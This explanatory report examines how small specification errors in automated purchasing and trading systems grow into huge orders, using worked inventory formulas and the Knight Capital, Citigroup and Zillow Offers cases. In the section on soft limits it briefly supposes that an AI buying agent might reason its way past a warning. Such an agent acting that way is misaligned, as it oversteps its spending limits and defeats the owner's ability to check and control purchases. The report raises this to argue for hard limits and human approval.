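# Limits on Automated Purchasing Systems: Preventing Costly Orders from Small Errors

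## How a small error becomes a large order

An automated purchasing system is software that decides what, when or how much to buy and places the order. The simplest systems follow fixed rules, such as reordering a product when stock runs low. More complex ones are AI agents, programs built on a language model that can search for goods, compare prices and pay on someone's behalf. Both kinds can place an order that no one has checked. This saves a lot of work, but it also removes the clerk who might have questioned a strange number.

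The errors behind very large orders are often mundane. A Tesco supermarket in Kirkwall, in Scotland's Orkney Islands, wanted 380 kilograms of bananas. An apparent "system glitch" kept the number but changed the unit, so the order became 380 boxes of about 100 bananas each, the radio station LBC reported. The Orcadian's *Bananas! Tesco give away free fruit after ordering glitch* put the delivery at almost seven tonnes. The store meant to send the surplus back to the mainland, but bad weather disrupted the ferries and staff gave the fruit away.

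### From data to payment

An automated purchase passes through five steps. The system takes in data on sales, stock on the shelf, incoming deliveries and prices. It then makes a forecast, usually of demand over the coming days. Next, it compares the forecast with an objective, such as a stock level that leaves only a small chance of running out. It turns the gap into an order, which names an item, a quantity, a unit and a supplier. Finally, the buyer pays the supplier or owes it money. Each step uses the previous step's result without checking it, so a mistake in the data can carry through to the payment, and the calculations in between can enlarge it.

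Rudner and Toner (2021), in *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, describe specification as the task of telling a machine learning system exactly what its designers want it to do. They distinguish what the designer wants (the ideal specification) from the proxy the designer writes down (the design specification) and from what the system does when it runs (the revealed specification). A shopkeeper's ideal specification might be enough lemonade for the next fortnight and no more than the storeroom holds. The design specification might be a target of 317 cases, calculated from a sales feed, and the revealed specification would be the order the system actually places.

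Rudner and Toner focus mainly on the objectives of learning systems. Purchasing needs a broader term, because a system with a sensible objective can still go wrong because of a label in a database. A specification error is a gap between what the owner wants and what the system's instructions, settings and data convey to it. Examples include wrong units, outdated defaults, wrong fields and loosely worded goals.

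People make the same errors when they order by hand. The owner of Sinclair General Stores, also in Orkney, wanted 80 Easter eggs but ordered 80 cases, or 720 eggs, for an island of about 500 people, according to the BBC's *Orkney shop orders more Easter eggs than population*. An order can also be for the wrong item. The Orcadian's *OIC count the cost of wheelie bin 'order processing error'* reports that Orkney Islands Council paid £16,000 for 990 wheelie bins that were too small for all but one of its five recycling vehicles. A goal such as "never run out" that doesn't mention cost or storage would be a specification error too, even if every number in the database were correct. A forecast ruined by a rainy August is not a specification error, because the owner gave the right instruction and was unlucky.

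### A wrong unit

How far an error grows depends on the rule that turns data into orders. One of the most common is the order-up-to rule, which buys the difference between a target stock level and the stock on hand plus on order. Willems (2001), in *Inventory Basics*, a set of teaching notes, calls the target the "base stock" and derives it like this:

target = μT + zσ√T

order = target − (stock on hand + stock on order)

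Here μ is average daily demand and σ is its standard deviation, a measure of how much demand varies from day to day. T is the number of days the stock has to cover, which is the time between reviews plus the delivery time. The first term covers expected sales. The second is safety stock, which covers higher-than-expected demand and grows with the square root of T because busy and quiet days partly cancel out. The safety factor z determines how much safety stock the shop holds. When z is 1.645, the shop has a 95% chance of not running out during the period, provided that demand follows a normal distribution and one day's sales do not depend on another's. If the stock already exceeds the target, the system orders nothing.

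Suppose a shop sells an average of 20 cases of a bottled drink a day, with a standard deviation of 6. It reviews its stock once a week and the supplier takes a week to deliver, so T is 14 days. The safety factor is 1.65, and the shop has 150 cases in stock or on order.

target = 20 × 14 + 1.65 × 6 × √14 = 280 + 37 = 317

order = 317 − 150 = 167

Suppose a software update makes the sales feed report single bottles, while the purchasing system still counts in cases of 24. The system then calculates average demand as 480 cases a day, with a standard deviation of 144.

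target = 480 × 14 + 1.65 × 144 × √14 = 6,720 + 889 = 7,609

order = 7,609 − 150 = 7,459

The shop has just bought more than a year's supply. The order is about 45 times too large, which may look strange, since the unit was wrong by a factor of only 24. The extra comes from the subtraction. The error multiplies the target by 24 but leaves the 150 cases of existing stock alone, so the shop subtracts a correct, small number from an inflated, large one. If S is the correct target, P the existing stock and k the unit error, then:

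wrong order ÷ right order = (kS − P) ÷ (S − P) = k + (k − 1) × P ÷ (S − P)

With these figures, the multiplier is 24 plus about 21, or about 45. If a shop has no stock, P is zero and the order is exactly 24 times too large. The multiplier is largest when the shop needs almost nothing. A shop with 300 cases in the back, for example, should order 17 cases but orders 7,309, about 430 times too many.

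The mismatch between fields causes the harm. If the stock count had also switched to bottles, it would have read 3,600, and the order would have been for about 4,009 cases. If the order form had switched too, the order would have been for 4,009 bottles, or 167 cases, and nobody would have noticed.

The error can also make orders too small. If the feed reports cases but the system expects bottles and divides by 24, the target falls to about 13 cases. The shop already has 150, so the system orders nothing each night until the shelf is nearly bare. This failure is also costly, and an upper limit on orders will not catch it.

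### A missing count

In this example, the units are correct again, but the owner moves the review from once a week to every night and leaves the target at 317. By an oversight, the new nightly job counts the stock on the shelf but not the orders already placed. All 150 cases are on the shelf at the start, 20 sell each day, and nothing arrives for a week.

| Night | Cases on shelf | Order if the rule counts earlier orders | Order if it does not | Running total if it does not |
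|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 150 | 167 | 167 | 167 |
| 2 | 130 | 20 | 187 | 354 |
| 3 | 110 | 20 | 207 | 561 |
| 4 | 90 | 20 | 227 | 788 |
| 5 | 70 | 20 | 247 | 1,035 |
| 6 | 50 | 20 | 267 | 1,302 |
| 7 | 30 | 20 | 287 | 1,589 |

The shop needed 287 cases over the week and bought 1,589. None of the seven orders looks odd to anyone used to the old weekly orders of about 140 cases, and each is a plausible amount for restocking a half-empty shelf. The shop bought too much because it calculated how much to restock seven times and placed an order each time.

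The longer delivery takes, the more nights the rule keeps buying. Here it orders another 140 cases on the eighth night, when the first delivery arrives, and stops on the ninth, once the shelf holds more than 317. By then it has ordered 1,729 cases, most of which are still in transit. A similar failure to keep count contributed to the trading firm Knight Capital's losses in 2012. Ignoring goods already on order is also one reason small changes in demand can grow as they pass along a supply chain.

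The two faults call for different limits. A per-order limit is a cap on the size, price or cost of one order. Suppose the shop sets it at 300 cases, roughly double a normal week. That cap blocks the order for 7,459 cases. Any cap between 167 and 7,458 would also have blocked it while allowing the correct order. But the 300-case cap allows all seven orders in the table. To stop even the second night's order of 187 cases, the cap would have to be within 20 cases of the previous night's correct order.

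A cumulative limit is a cap on the total bought, spent or held during a period or task. A limit of 400 cases in any seven days allows the orders on the first two nights and blocks the third, which would have brought the total to 561. The shop ends the week with 67 excess cases instead of 1,302.

A cumulative limit that tight would also have stopped the unit error, but per-order limits are still useful because cumulative limits usually have to cover many products. A monthly budget for a whole supermarket must be large, and a single order for far too much lemonade could fit within it.

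The example shows two mistakes in designing these limits. The first is to have the cumulative limit read its total from the same broken field as the purchasing rule. It would then read zero outstanding orders every night and approve every new one, so it needs its own tally. The second is to trim an oversized order down to the cap rather than reject it. With the target stuck at 7,609, the system would buy 300 cases a night for weeks, replacing one large order that a per-order limit could catch with a series of smaller orders that it would allow.

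Financial regulators have reached much the same position. Trading firms often split a large "parent" order into small "child" orders. In a 2026 briefing on the website of the Dutch regulator AFM, the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) states that limits on the child orders alone are not sufficient. Firms should also limit the parent order and check the running total of the child orders, in case the executing algorithm goes into a loop. In the United States, the Securities and Exchange Commission's Rule 15c3-5, as reproduced by LegalFix, requires brokers to reject orders that would exceed aggregate credit or capital thresholds. They must also reject apparent duplicates and orders that are too large, whether individually or when added up over a brief interval. *Market Access Rule*, a page of inspection findings from FINRA, which oversees American brokers, still lists firms that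 rely on several separate controls and fail to consider them together.

Government purchase cards, which are issued to human buyers, have the same two limits. *Card/Account Holders and Approving Officials Purchase Training*, a course from GSA, the US agency that runs the card programme, describes a single purchase limit and a monthly limit, and prohibits splitting a purchase to get under either one. In its example, a buyer needs a hundred widgets and asks the store to ring them up as two transactions. The federal guidance in *Split Purchases* also counts it as a split when several cardholders under one supervisor buy the same item on the same day, if the total need was known and exceeds the limit. Purchasing software can have a similar problem, because ten programs that each stay within their own cumulative limit can together buy ten times what the owner intended.

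### Four places for a bound

A limit can apply to the input or estimate, the objective, the order itself, or the authority to spend. Each kind of limit misses different errors.

A bound on the input tests the data before the rule uses it. A check that compares today's demand with last month's would have flagged a jump from 20 to 480 before any order existed. It is also the only one of the four with much chance of catching errors that make orders too small. A common source of these errors in retail is "phantom inventory", stock that appears in the records but not on the shelf. *60% of all retail stock records are wrong, shows new research*, a press release from ECR Retail Loss, describes a study of 1.3 million stock audits at six grocery retailers. According to Cardiff University (2026), the researchers built a model that predicts which records are wrong, so that staff can count those products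 first. It identifies genuine errors correctly about nine times out of ten and flags more than 80% of phantom inventory before it causes significant lost sales. This is a useful filter, but it still leaves up to a fifth of the phantom stock in the records, and the purchasing rule will count that stock as real.

A new way of counting can add errors. Starbucks dropped an AI stock-counting app in 2026, nine months after deploying it, following reports that it miscounted and mislabelled items (Rogelberg, 2026, *Starbucks quietly retired its AI agent just months after deployment*). One shift supervisor told Rogelberg that when the app counted too much of a product, the store did not receive enough of it. This is a single employee's account, but it fits the order-up-to rule, under which each case that is counted but not in stock reduces the order by one case.

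A purchasing system can be given a bounded objective, which is a goal whose value stops rising, or starts to fall, once a target is reached. The order-up-to rule already has something similar, since it stops buying at 317 cases. That limit failed under both faults because the wrong unit changed the target and the missing count hid progress towards it. Such a limit is only as reliable as the numbers used to set the target and measure the distance to it.

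The per-order and cumulative limits above are bounds on the action when the system applies them at the moment of ordering. They don't depend on the reason for an order, so a cap of 300 cases stops a larger order whether the cause is a wrong unit, a bad forecast or a strange goal. For the same reason, they miss errors that don't change the quantity. The council's 990 bins cost about £16 each, and a cap on number or price that allowed the right bins would most likely have allowed the wrong ones.

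The last place to set a limit is the authority to spend, which lies outside the purchasing system. On the US government's cards, a coordinator sets each account's limits according to the holder's delegated authority and the office's budget, and any transaction above them is declined, according to GSA. The coordinator can also block whole categories of merchant. These limits hold even if the purchasing software is entirely wrong. They are coarse, however, because a payment system mostly deals in money and merchants and has no information about how much lemonade a shop can sell. They may also act too late if the supplier delivers first and bills later.

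### Who can override a limit

A cap does little if the party it restrains can switch it off. A hard limit blocks an order, and the person or program placing the order cannot override it. A soft limit is a warning that they can dismiss. Under ESMA's briefing, a block that a trader or trading desk can lift is not a hard limit, even if it stops the order for a while, and traders must not be able to get around a hard limit by splitting the order. Changing a hard limit requires a review that involves risk and compliance staff. ESMA obliges firms that use trading algorithms to have hard limits and strongly recommends soft limits as well, with lower thresholds so that the warning comes before the block.

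People tend to dismiss soft-limit warnings by reflex, and regulators mostly advise making the warnings harder to dismiss. ESMA suggests requiring traders to do something active, such as retyping the order details. FINRA commends firms whose staff record why they released an order and whose supervisors then review the reasons. These measures assume that a person is placing the order. When a program places it, the programmer has already decided what happens at a soft limit, and if the program only logs the warning, the order goes through. An AI agent might heed the warning or might reason its way past it. When software does the buying, any limit that matters has to be hard or has to bring in a person.

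A confirmation step requires the system to get a person's approval before it commits to a purchase. How much it helps depends on what the person sees. A manager who reads "7,459 cases, last order 140" will probably stop. One who reads "7,459 units" may take them for bottles and approve the order, since 7,459 bottles would be a little over 300 cases. A manager who approves the nightly orders one at a time sees 227 cases on the fourth night, finds nothing wrong and approves the order. A confirmation step therefore has the same weakness as a per-order limit against the missing count, unless the screen also shows the running total.

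### When the limit is too low

Tight limits catch more errors, but they also block orders that the owner would have wanted. Suppose a heatwave doubles sales of the drink to 40 cases a day. The target rises to 597 cases, and with 150 in stock the right order is 447. The per-order cap of 300 and the weekly cap of 400 both block it, just as they would block an order of that size caused by a faulty feed. The shop's stock lasts less than four days, and each day of delay beyond the normal delivery time then loses about 40 cases of sales.

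In 2025, the US government cut the limit on most employees' purchase and travel cards to $1. *Elon Musk's DOGE slapped a $1 limit on government credit cards* (Ivanova, 2025) compiles reports of the effects from several news outlets. Social Security staff could not create shipping labels, a Food and Drug Administration laboratory ran short of pipette tips, and another federal employee could not pay a $619 monthly bill for cloud computing. Environmental Protection Agency staff could not buy the liquid nitrogen that preserves samples, and one employee there described divisions bartering with each other for supplies. The General Services Administration called the limit a common practice for reducing risk and pointed to an approval process for critical purchases. These anecdotes from frustrated employees do not measure how much waste the limit prevented, but they show that when nearly every purchase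 becomes an exception, staff depend on the approval process even for routine purchases.

Constant checking adds work even when nothing gets blocked. Restaurant Technology News' *Why Starbucks Was Right to Pull the Plug* (2026) observes that if a barista using the Starbucks app has to correct one count and then recheck the rest, the automation has only added a step to the manual job. Confirmation steps add work in the same way. They also cause approval fatigue, in which people check each request less carefully as requests multiply, so a threshold low enough to query every order may catch fewer errors than a higher one.

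One solution is to set the limit for ordinary weeks and let someone other than the buyer raise it for a stated time. The shop's owner could raise both caps to 500 cases for the heatwave. FINRA recommends this kind of procedure for brokers, with approval, a written reason and a return to the old value afterwards. It has found firms with no adequate procedure for restoring the old value. Without one, the shop's caps would still be 500 in November, when the drink sells 20 cases a day again and an order for 447 can only be a mistake.

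## Knight Capital and Citigroup: what stopped the orders and what did not

Some of the best-documented runaway orders come from share trading, because regulators such as the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) investigate large errors and publish their findings. The American broker Knight Capital and Citigroup both had limits in place when their errors occurred. In 2012 Knight lost more than $460 million after a program failed to track the shares it had already traded. In 2022 a trader at Citigroup's London business tried to sell $58 million of shares but created an order for $444 billion.

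### Knight's lost count

Knight accounted for about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. One of its main systems was an automated router that received "parent" orders from elsewhere in the firm and sent smaller "child" orders to the exchanges. If a customer wants 1,000 shares and each exchange has only 100 on offer, the router sends child orders for 100 shares each. It has to count the shares it has bought and stop when the count reaches 1,000.

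According to the SEC's settlement order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the failure began with a disused piece of code called Power Peg. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left it on its servers. In 2005 the firm moved the function that counted filled shares to an earlier point in the router's program and did not test Power Peg afterwards. The move had disabled the count, so if Power Peg were switched on again, it would keep sending child orders after the parent order was full.

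In July 2012 Knight was preparing for a new New York Stock Exchange programme for small investors' orders. Its programmers wrote code to replace Power Peg and reused the old flag, a yes-or-no marker on each order that had once switched Power Peg on. Staff installed the new code in stages from 27 July, but a technician missed one of the router's eight servers. No one checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure that required a check. A "yes" now switched on the new code on seven servers but still switched on Power Peg on the eighth. This was the same kind of specification error as the shop's cases and bottles, because two parts of one system read the same data differently.

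After the market opened at 9:30 on 1 August, the eighth server received 212 small customer orders with the flag set to "yes" and sent child orders for each without stopping. Another part of Knight's system had recorded that the parent orders were filled, but the router never received this information. In about 45 minutes the router made more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks, or nearly 19,000 trades for each customer order. Knight ended up owning about $3.5 billion of shares in 80 companies. In 74 others, it had sold about $3.15 billion of shares that it did not own and would have to buy back.

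The average trade was for about 100 shares. A per-order limit low enough to catch trades of that size would also have stopped Knight's ordinary business. The error was visible only in the total, as with the shop whose nightly orders ignored the earlier ones.

### Warnings that could not stop an order

From about 8:01 that morning, an hour and a half before the market opened, a separate group of pre-market orders caused an internal system to send emails naming the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight staff received 97 of these emails before 9:30. Knight had not designed them as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. The SEC concluded that Knight could have prevented the whole event by making the emails part of its monitoring. However, the emails could not stop the router from trading at 9:30 unless someone read one and acted.

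The router had a price limit that kept purchases to no more than 9.5% above the best available offer and sales to no more than 9.5% below the best bid, measured when the parent order arrived. But the limit did not cover orders that arrived before the market opened and were meant for the opening auction, and all 212 orders were of that type. Even if it had covered them, it would probably not have stopped most of the trading, because prices moved by more than 10% in only 37 of the 154 stocks.

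The most direct evidence of the error was in an account that Knight called the 33 Account. Among other things, it held trades that the firm's systems could not match to the unfilled part of any parent order, and Power Peg was producing millions of these. Knight had set a $2 million position limit on the account. At a steady pace, the unwanted positions would have grown by about $2.5 million a second, passing the limit almost immediately. This did not stop the orders because Knight had not connected the limit to any system that could block them.

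That left Knight relying on people to watch its main risk monitor, which displayed positions after the trades had taken place. The monitor sent no automatic alerts and did not display the limits, so whoever was watching had to know them already. When trading was heavy, it fell behind and gave wrong figures. Senior staff noticed a large position building up in the 33 Account when the market opened, but the account mixed positions from several sources, so they could not quickly tell where this one came from.

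Knight had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system from the market, so its technology staff tried to repair the router while it was still trading. They removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working correctly. Removing an update is a sensible response when trouble follows it, but here it made matters worse because the seven servers went back to reading the flag as an instruction to run Power Peg. A hard limit on the total would have halted the router and let the staff look for the cause while no more orders were going out.

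Knight had made a less costly mistake the previous October, when one of its desks used leftover test data to quote prices and lost nearly $7.5 million. The firm changed that system and added an item to a checklist, but did not consider whether other systems might send wrong orders for other reasons.

### What Rule 15c3-5 requires

US law already required the limit that Knight lacked. Rule 15c3-5, which requires brokers to cap both single orders and totals, took effect in January 2011. Brokers had to comply from July, but the SEC gave them until November to meet some requirements.

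The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010) gives an example close to what happened at Knight. A faulty algorithm sends 1,000 orders a second, each for 300 shares at $20. If staff take two minutes to notice, the algorithm will have entered 120,000 orders worth $720 million. The SEC therefore requires automatic limits that reject an order before it reaches an exchange. The broker must control these limits, even when the orders come from a customer's software.

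The SEC requires brokers to include the orders they have entered in the running total. It rejected some commenters' proposal to count only completed trades, because a fast system can build up a large exposure before any trades are reported back. Brokers may discount the entered orders if a tested model shows that only some will trade. The equivalent in a purchasing system is to count stock on order as well as stock on the shelf. Knight had position limits for some of its trading groups, but these did not count outstanding orders.

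A broker that uses several exchanges may divide a customer's limit among them. In the SEC's example, a customer with a $1 million limit and access to five exchanges gets $200,000 at each. Even if the customer leaves one exchange's share unused, the broker may not raise another's. Dividing the limit leaves some of it unused, but it keeps the total within $1 million even if the five systems share no data. The same method would work for several purchasing programs that draw on one budget.

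The rule covers prices as well as sizes, and another of the SEC's examples shows why. Someone who wants to buy 2,000 shares at $2 types in 2 shares at $2,000. Both orders are worth $4,000, so a cap on order value would let the mistake through. A comparison with the current market price would catch it.

Brokers later asked whether they could let a bad order through and cancel it immediately. SEC staff said no in *Responses to Frequently Asked Questions Concerning Risk Management Controls* (2014), partly because the order might trade first. They allowed a broker to raise a threshold that has blocked orders, provided the broker documents the reason. A broker should also be ready to explain why it chose a threshold and how it meaningfully limits the broker's exposure.

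Knight believed that it complied with the rule because its staff had listed the firm's existing controls and confirmed that they worked as intended. The staff never considered what would happen if the router malfunctioned. A list of existing controls is unlikely to reveal a missing one. It would have been better to imagine the router sending orders uncontrollably and ask what would stop it. Knight paid $12 million to settle the charges (SEC, 2013).

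One control the SEC found missing was a comparison between the orders leaving the router and those entering it. Unlike most limits, this one doesn't require anyone to guess the right level. A parent order for 1,000 shares should never lead to purchases of more than 1,000. A purchasing system can use the same control wherever a person approves a total before software places the individual orders.

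### Citigroup's $444 billion basket

On 2 May 2022, a public holiday in Britain, a client asked Citigroup's London trading business to take the other side of a large sale of stock index futures. To offset part of the risk, a trader planned to start by selling a basket of European shares worth $58 million. One of the tools for building such baskets was unavailable, so the trader typed the order directly into the desk's order management system. The system had separate fields for the basket's value in dollars and the number of index units, and the trader entered 58 million in the units field. Each unit was worth about $7,684, so the basket came to roughly $444 billion of shares in 349 companies.

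The trader did check the order's size, but the field he or she checked happened to show the expected number. According to the *Final Notice* (2024) in which Britain's Financial Conduct Authority fined the firm, this field normally shows the number of units multiplied by the index price. The price feed was down, so the system substituted a price of −1 and the field displayed −58,000,000. The trader was expecting 58 million. Other fields on the screen showed the true value, but the trader didn't check them. Leaving the field blank would have been much safer than using a default price that produced a plausible number.

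The FCA traced the basket through the bank's systems, with rounded values:

| Stage | Stock orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Basket the trader created | 349 | $444 billion |
| Stopped by hard limits in the order management system | 58 | $248 billion |
| Sent on to the algorithmic trading system | 291 | $196 billion |
| Rejected there because of missing data or closed markets | 7 | $7 billion |
| Accepted for trading | 284 | $189 billion |
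| Suspended by automatic controls after trading began | 242 | $163 billion |
| Still active until the trader cancelled | 42 | $24.6 billion |
| Shares actually sold | parts of 283 | $1.4 billion |

The hard limits blocked more than half of the basket by value, but the rest was still over 3,000 times what the trader wanted to sell. The limits applied to each stock separately and allowed up to $2 billion or 200 million shares. The average stock order would have been about $166,000 in the intended basket but was about $1.3 billion in the mistaken one, still below the $2 billion limit.

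The system also removed only the 58 orders that broke the limit and went ahead with the other 291. When 58 orders in one basket break a limit that high, the rest are almost certainly wrong too, because they all come from the same number in the same field. Removing only the 58 is close to the mistake of trimming an oversized order down to the cap.

### Eighteen lines out of 711

At 8:56, a single pop-up window listed 711 warnings, 18 at a time, so reading them all would have taken 40 screens. The *Final Notice* (2024) from the Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises the safety and soundness of large British financial firms, attributes 65 of the warnings to hard limits and the rest to soft limits. The trader could choose "Override soft warnings" or "Cancel all" without scrolling down first, and chose to override.

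One of those soft limits applied to the value of the whole basket. Citigroup had set it at $100 million, and the mistaken basket was more than 4,000 times that size. The warning for this limit was at the bottom of the list, and it did not show the basket's value because the price feed was down. Instead it read "Due to lack of market data, Wave notional cannot be found". "Wave notional" was the desk's term for the total value of a basket. When a system cannot calculate whether an order is within its limit, the safe response is to block the order until it can.

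A window headed "Final Trade Confirmation" then gave the number of orders and their total value, about $196 billion. This time the figure was correct, but the trader clicked OK. Someone who has already checked the size and dismissed a list of warnings may not read the next window carefully. The bank also relied on the person who had made the mistake to find it. A second person who knew only that the desk wanted to sell $58 million would have been more likely to notice it.

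Citigroup had evidence that its soft limits were weak. In August 2020 its internal auditors reported that no one in the region monitored whether traders were right to override them. That November a trader on the same desk closed a pop-up about price limits because, the trader said, it appeared frequently as a result of data problems. The pop-up turned out to be a sign of a software fault. The Prudential Regulation Authority concluded that traders could easily click through the warnings. People who approve purchases by AI agents can also get into the habit of clicking through warnings.

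### After the trader clicked OK

The remaining orders went to an algorithm that divides a large order into small pieces and sells them gradually, aiming for the day's average price weighted by trading volume. It had sold $1.4 billion, less than 1% of the $189 billion it accepted, when the trader cancelled the orders about 14 minutes later. The algorithm probably did as much as any of the limits to contain the loss, although nobody chose it as a safeguard against typing errors.

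Automatic controls also suspended 242 of the orders while they were trading. One control halted trading in any stock whose price had moved by a set percentage since the order arrived. Citigroup had raised that threshold from 5% to 15% in March 2020, when the pandemic made markets volatile, and did not review it until after the incident. At 15%, the control suspended only eight orders, and the FCA found that the 5% threshold would have reduced the amount sold. The shop had the same problem when its caps stayed at 500 cases in November.

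The monitoring teams did not help in time. The system posted an alert for each of the 284 orders as it arrived, because all were worth more than $25 million. The team that normally watched these alerts was on leave and had handed over to another desk eight minutes before the pop-up appeared. As European shares fell, that desk was answering clients' questions, calling other desks and checking newswires to find the cause, but it did not connect the fall with the alerts in its own monitoring system. A second team's software filtered out 226 of 234 suspension alerts. That team emailed the desk at 9:31, 20 minutes after the episode ended.

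The trader found the error at 9:07 on a risk screen that showed a large and growing bet against European shares, and cancelled the orders at 9:10 after several attempts. By then an index of European shares outside Britain had fallen just over 4% from its previous close. Citigroup lost $48 million. Each of the 284 orders exceeded the bank's existing $25 million alert threshold, so none would have traded if that threshold had been a hard limit.

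### The limits that were missing

Both British regulators put most of the blame on the lack of a hard limit on the value of a whole basket. Citigroup's New York desk had had such a limit since 2013, set at $4 billion by 2022, but the bank had never extended it to London. London did have a hard limit that blocked any order for more than 95% of a stock's average daily trading volume, but it covered only orders that bypassed the trading algorithms. The FCA found that either limit, had it applied, would have stopped the entire basket. Within two weeks Citigroup had applied both to the desk, cut the cap for each stock from $2 billion to $250 million and returned the price control to 5%.

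A $4 billion limit is still very loose. It would allow a mistaken order for $3.9 billion, which is 67 times what the trader wanted to sell and nearly three times what the bank sold by mistake. The desk does need a fairly high limit, since the trader expected to see a position of over $1 billion that morning. The volume limit adjusts better because it is tighter for stocks that trade less. A shop can get a similar effect by capping each order at a few weeks' sales of that product, provided the sales figure does not come from the same feed as the order.

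Knight and Citigroup needed different remedies. Knight's child orders were all small, so only a cumulative limit could have caught them, and none of Knight's cumulative limits could block an order. Citigroup's whole error was in one instruction, so a single hard limit on that instruction would have been enough. The bank measured the right quantity and had a sensible threshold, $100 million, but let the trader decide whether to proceed.

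More hard limits alone might not have been enough for Citigroup, where such controls had failed before. In January 2021 the bank switched off some checks in its order router because another system already made them. A software bug switched off the router's control on duplicate orders as well. That May the router began sending about 600 orders a second for a single stock, and it had sent more than a million before staff cancelled the parent order. The exchange noticed first. Citigroup's monitoring teams had received no alerts because the disabled control would have sent them.

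Traders elsewhere in the business could change their own limits. Between January 2020 and February 2021, they changed the maximum value in an automated quoting system about 985 times without the required approval. They raised it 31 of those times, so the maximum was in effect a soft limit.

The Prudential Regulation Authority also criticised how Citigroup tested its controls. The bank tested each system separately and never followed an order through all of them, so it had not tested what would happen in later systems if someone dismissed a warning by mistake. The owner of a purchasing system can easily run an equivalent test by putting an absurd order into a test copy, approving every warning and checking whether anything stops the order before it reaches the supplier.

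### How buying goods differs

Knight's unwanted positions grew by millions of dollars a second, too fast for anyone to approve each order or work out what was wrong. A shop that orders once a night can usually wait an hour for a manager's approval, and may be able to cancel before the supplier loads the lorry. Confirmation steps should therefore be more useful in purchasing than in trading, but only if someone uses the extra time to check the order. The trader at Citigroup could have looked at the $196 billion for as long as necessary, but still missed the error.

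Trading firms can also limit the loss from a mistaken order by making the opposite trade. Knight's loss was about 7% of the value of its unwanted positions, and Citigroup's was about 3% of what it sold. The Tesco in Kirkwall gave its surplus bananas away. A shop can lose most of the purchase price on an error of the same size, and may also pay for storage or disposal, so it has reason to set its caps closer to its normal orders than a trading firm would. Its supplier may run out of stock before the order gets very large, but the shop can't rely on that.

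Finally, the law requires brokers to have limits, largely because their errors harm other people. During those 45 minutes, Knight's trades made up more than half of the volume in 37 stocks, and other investors bought or sold at distorted prices. A shop that buys too much lemonade mainly hurts itself, and the trading rules do not apply to it, so its owner has to decide whether to have a limit.

Regulation has not solved the problem, even for brokers. Knight was the SEC's first case under Rule 15c3-5, and Citigroup was the Prudential Regulation Authority's first under its algorithmic trading rules, according to 11KBW (2024), the chambers of a barrister who advised the regulator. In both countries, enforcement began only after a large loss. FindKnowDo's *FINRA Highlights Compliance Focus for 2026*, a summary of findings by the body that oversees American brokers, still lists firms that set unreasonable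 capital and credit thresholds. In Britain, the FCA reviewed trading firms' controls in 2025 and found that some firms had not made clear who was responsible for those controls, according to Linklaters' *FCA finds shortcomings in algorithmic trading controls*.

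## Zillow Offers: small forecast errors across thousands of purchases

An offer of $312,000 for a house worth $300,000 is less obviously wrong than an order for $444 billion of shares, and a company can make thousands of such offers before it finds out that they were too high. From 2018 to 2021 the American property website Zillow ran a business called Zillow Offers, which bought houses from their owners for cash, renovated them and resold them. The industry calls such companies iBuyers, short for "instant buyers". In November 2021 Zillow announced that it had written down the value of its houses by $304 million and would close the business. Neither Zillow nor the investors who sued it blamed a mistyped quantity or a broken data feed.

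### Pricing a house for resale

Zillow was well known for the Zestimate, an automated estimate of a house's current value, but an iBuyer needs to predict what the house will sell for after renovation. On its results call, Zillow (2021) told investors that the business had depended on forecasting prices three to six months ahead. A company can check an estimate of today's price against today's sales, but it can't check a forecast until the house is resold.

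The best public description of how Zillow set its offers is an allegation in the investors' complaint. Zillow originally combined an algorithm's price with the judgement of specialist analysts, according to the summary of the complaint in *Jaeger v Zillow Order Granting Class Certification Motion* (U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington, 2024). In February 2021 the company announced that algorithms would generate its initial offers to some owners, according to Law Street Media's *Zillow Offers Securities Suit to Proceed After One Claim Dismissed*.

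Zillow left itself little room for error. It tried to keep its average profit or loss per house within 2% of breaking even, or $6,000 either way on a $300,000 house. The company expected steady profits only once it was much larger, and it aimed to buy 5,000 houses a month. A volume goal like this makes careful pricing harder, because managers know within weeks whether they have bought too few houses but may not know for months whether they have paid too much.

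### Five times as many houses

Zillow bought 1,856 houses and sold 1,965 in the first quarter of 2021 (Zillow, 2021). In the third quarter it bought 9,680 and sold 3,032 (Michigan Public, 2021). Zillow's *Reported Consolidated Results* (2021) show that the value of its inventory rose from $491 million at the end of 2020 to $3.76 billion nine months later. Much of the money came from lenders, and Zillow's borrowings under its credit facilities rose from $987 million to $2.67 billion in one quarter, according to ZDNet's *Zillow says difficulty of forecasting, huge capital need felled home buying business*.

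Zillow could not renovate and resell houses as fast as it bought them. The company blamed a labour shortage and admitted that it had overestimated how quickly it could expand. The investors alleged that it had also cut contractors' rates and the amount of work on each house, leading many contractors to turn down its jobs. Because the houses took longer to sell, Zillow's forecasts had to stay accurate for longer.

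On 18 October 2021 Zillow confirmed that it would stop agreeing to new purchases for the rest of the year, and on 2 November it announced that it would close Zillow Offers. In its results release, Zillow (2021) attributed the $304 million write-down to buying houses for more than it now expected to sell them for. It expected to lose another $240 million to $265 million in the fourth quarter, mainly on houses it had already agreed to buy. It would also lay off a quarter of its staff as part of the closure.

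Zillow gave forecast error as the reason. Its unit economics had swung from a profit of 5.76% in the second quarter to an expected loss of 5% to 7% in the fourth. The chief executive, Rich Barton, said the error rate had been "far more volatile than we thought possible", according to Inman's *Zillow sees revenue tick up as tension mounts over iBuyer fallout* (2021). Barton thought Zillow could fix its forecasts in most markets. But the business needed to be perhaps 10 or 20 times larger to compete, and at that size another such error might endanger the whole company.

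The write-down was a forecast, since Zillow calculated it from the prices it expected to get. Three months later, Zillow (2022) told shareholders that it was selling the houses faster than expected and on better terms than projected. The eventual loss on the houses may therefore have been smaller than the headlines suggested.

### How accurate estimates can still lose money

A buyer can overpay even if its estimates are right on average. Suppose that every house is worth $300,000 and that the buyer's estimates have a normally distributed error with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of $15,000. The buyer offers its estimate for each house. Every owner knows the true value and rejects any offer below it. Owners therefore turn down half of the offers, and the buyer ends up with only the houses it overvalued.

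average overpayment = σ × √(2/π) = 15,000 × 0.798 ≈ $12,000

The buyer must make about 20,000 offers to buy 10,000 houses, and it overpays by about $120 million in total. An auditor who checked all 20,000 estimates would find an average error close to zero and might well conclude that the model was fine. Economists call this overpayment the winner's curse, after auctions in which the winner tends to be the bidder who most overestimated the prize.

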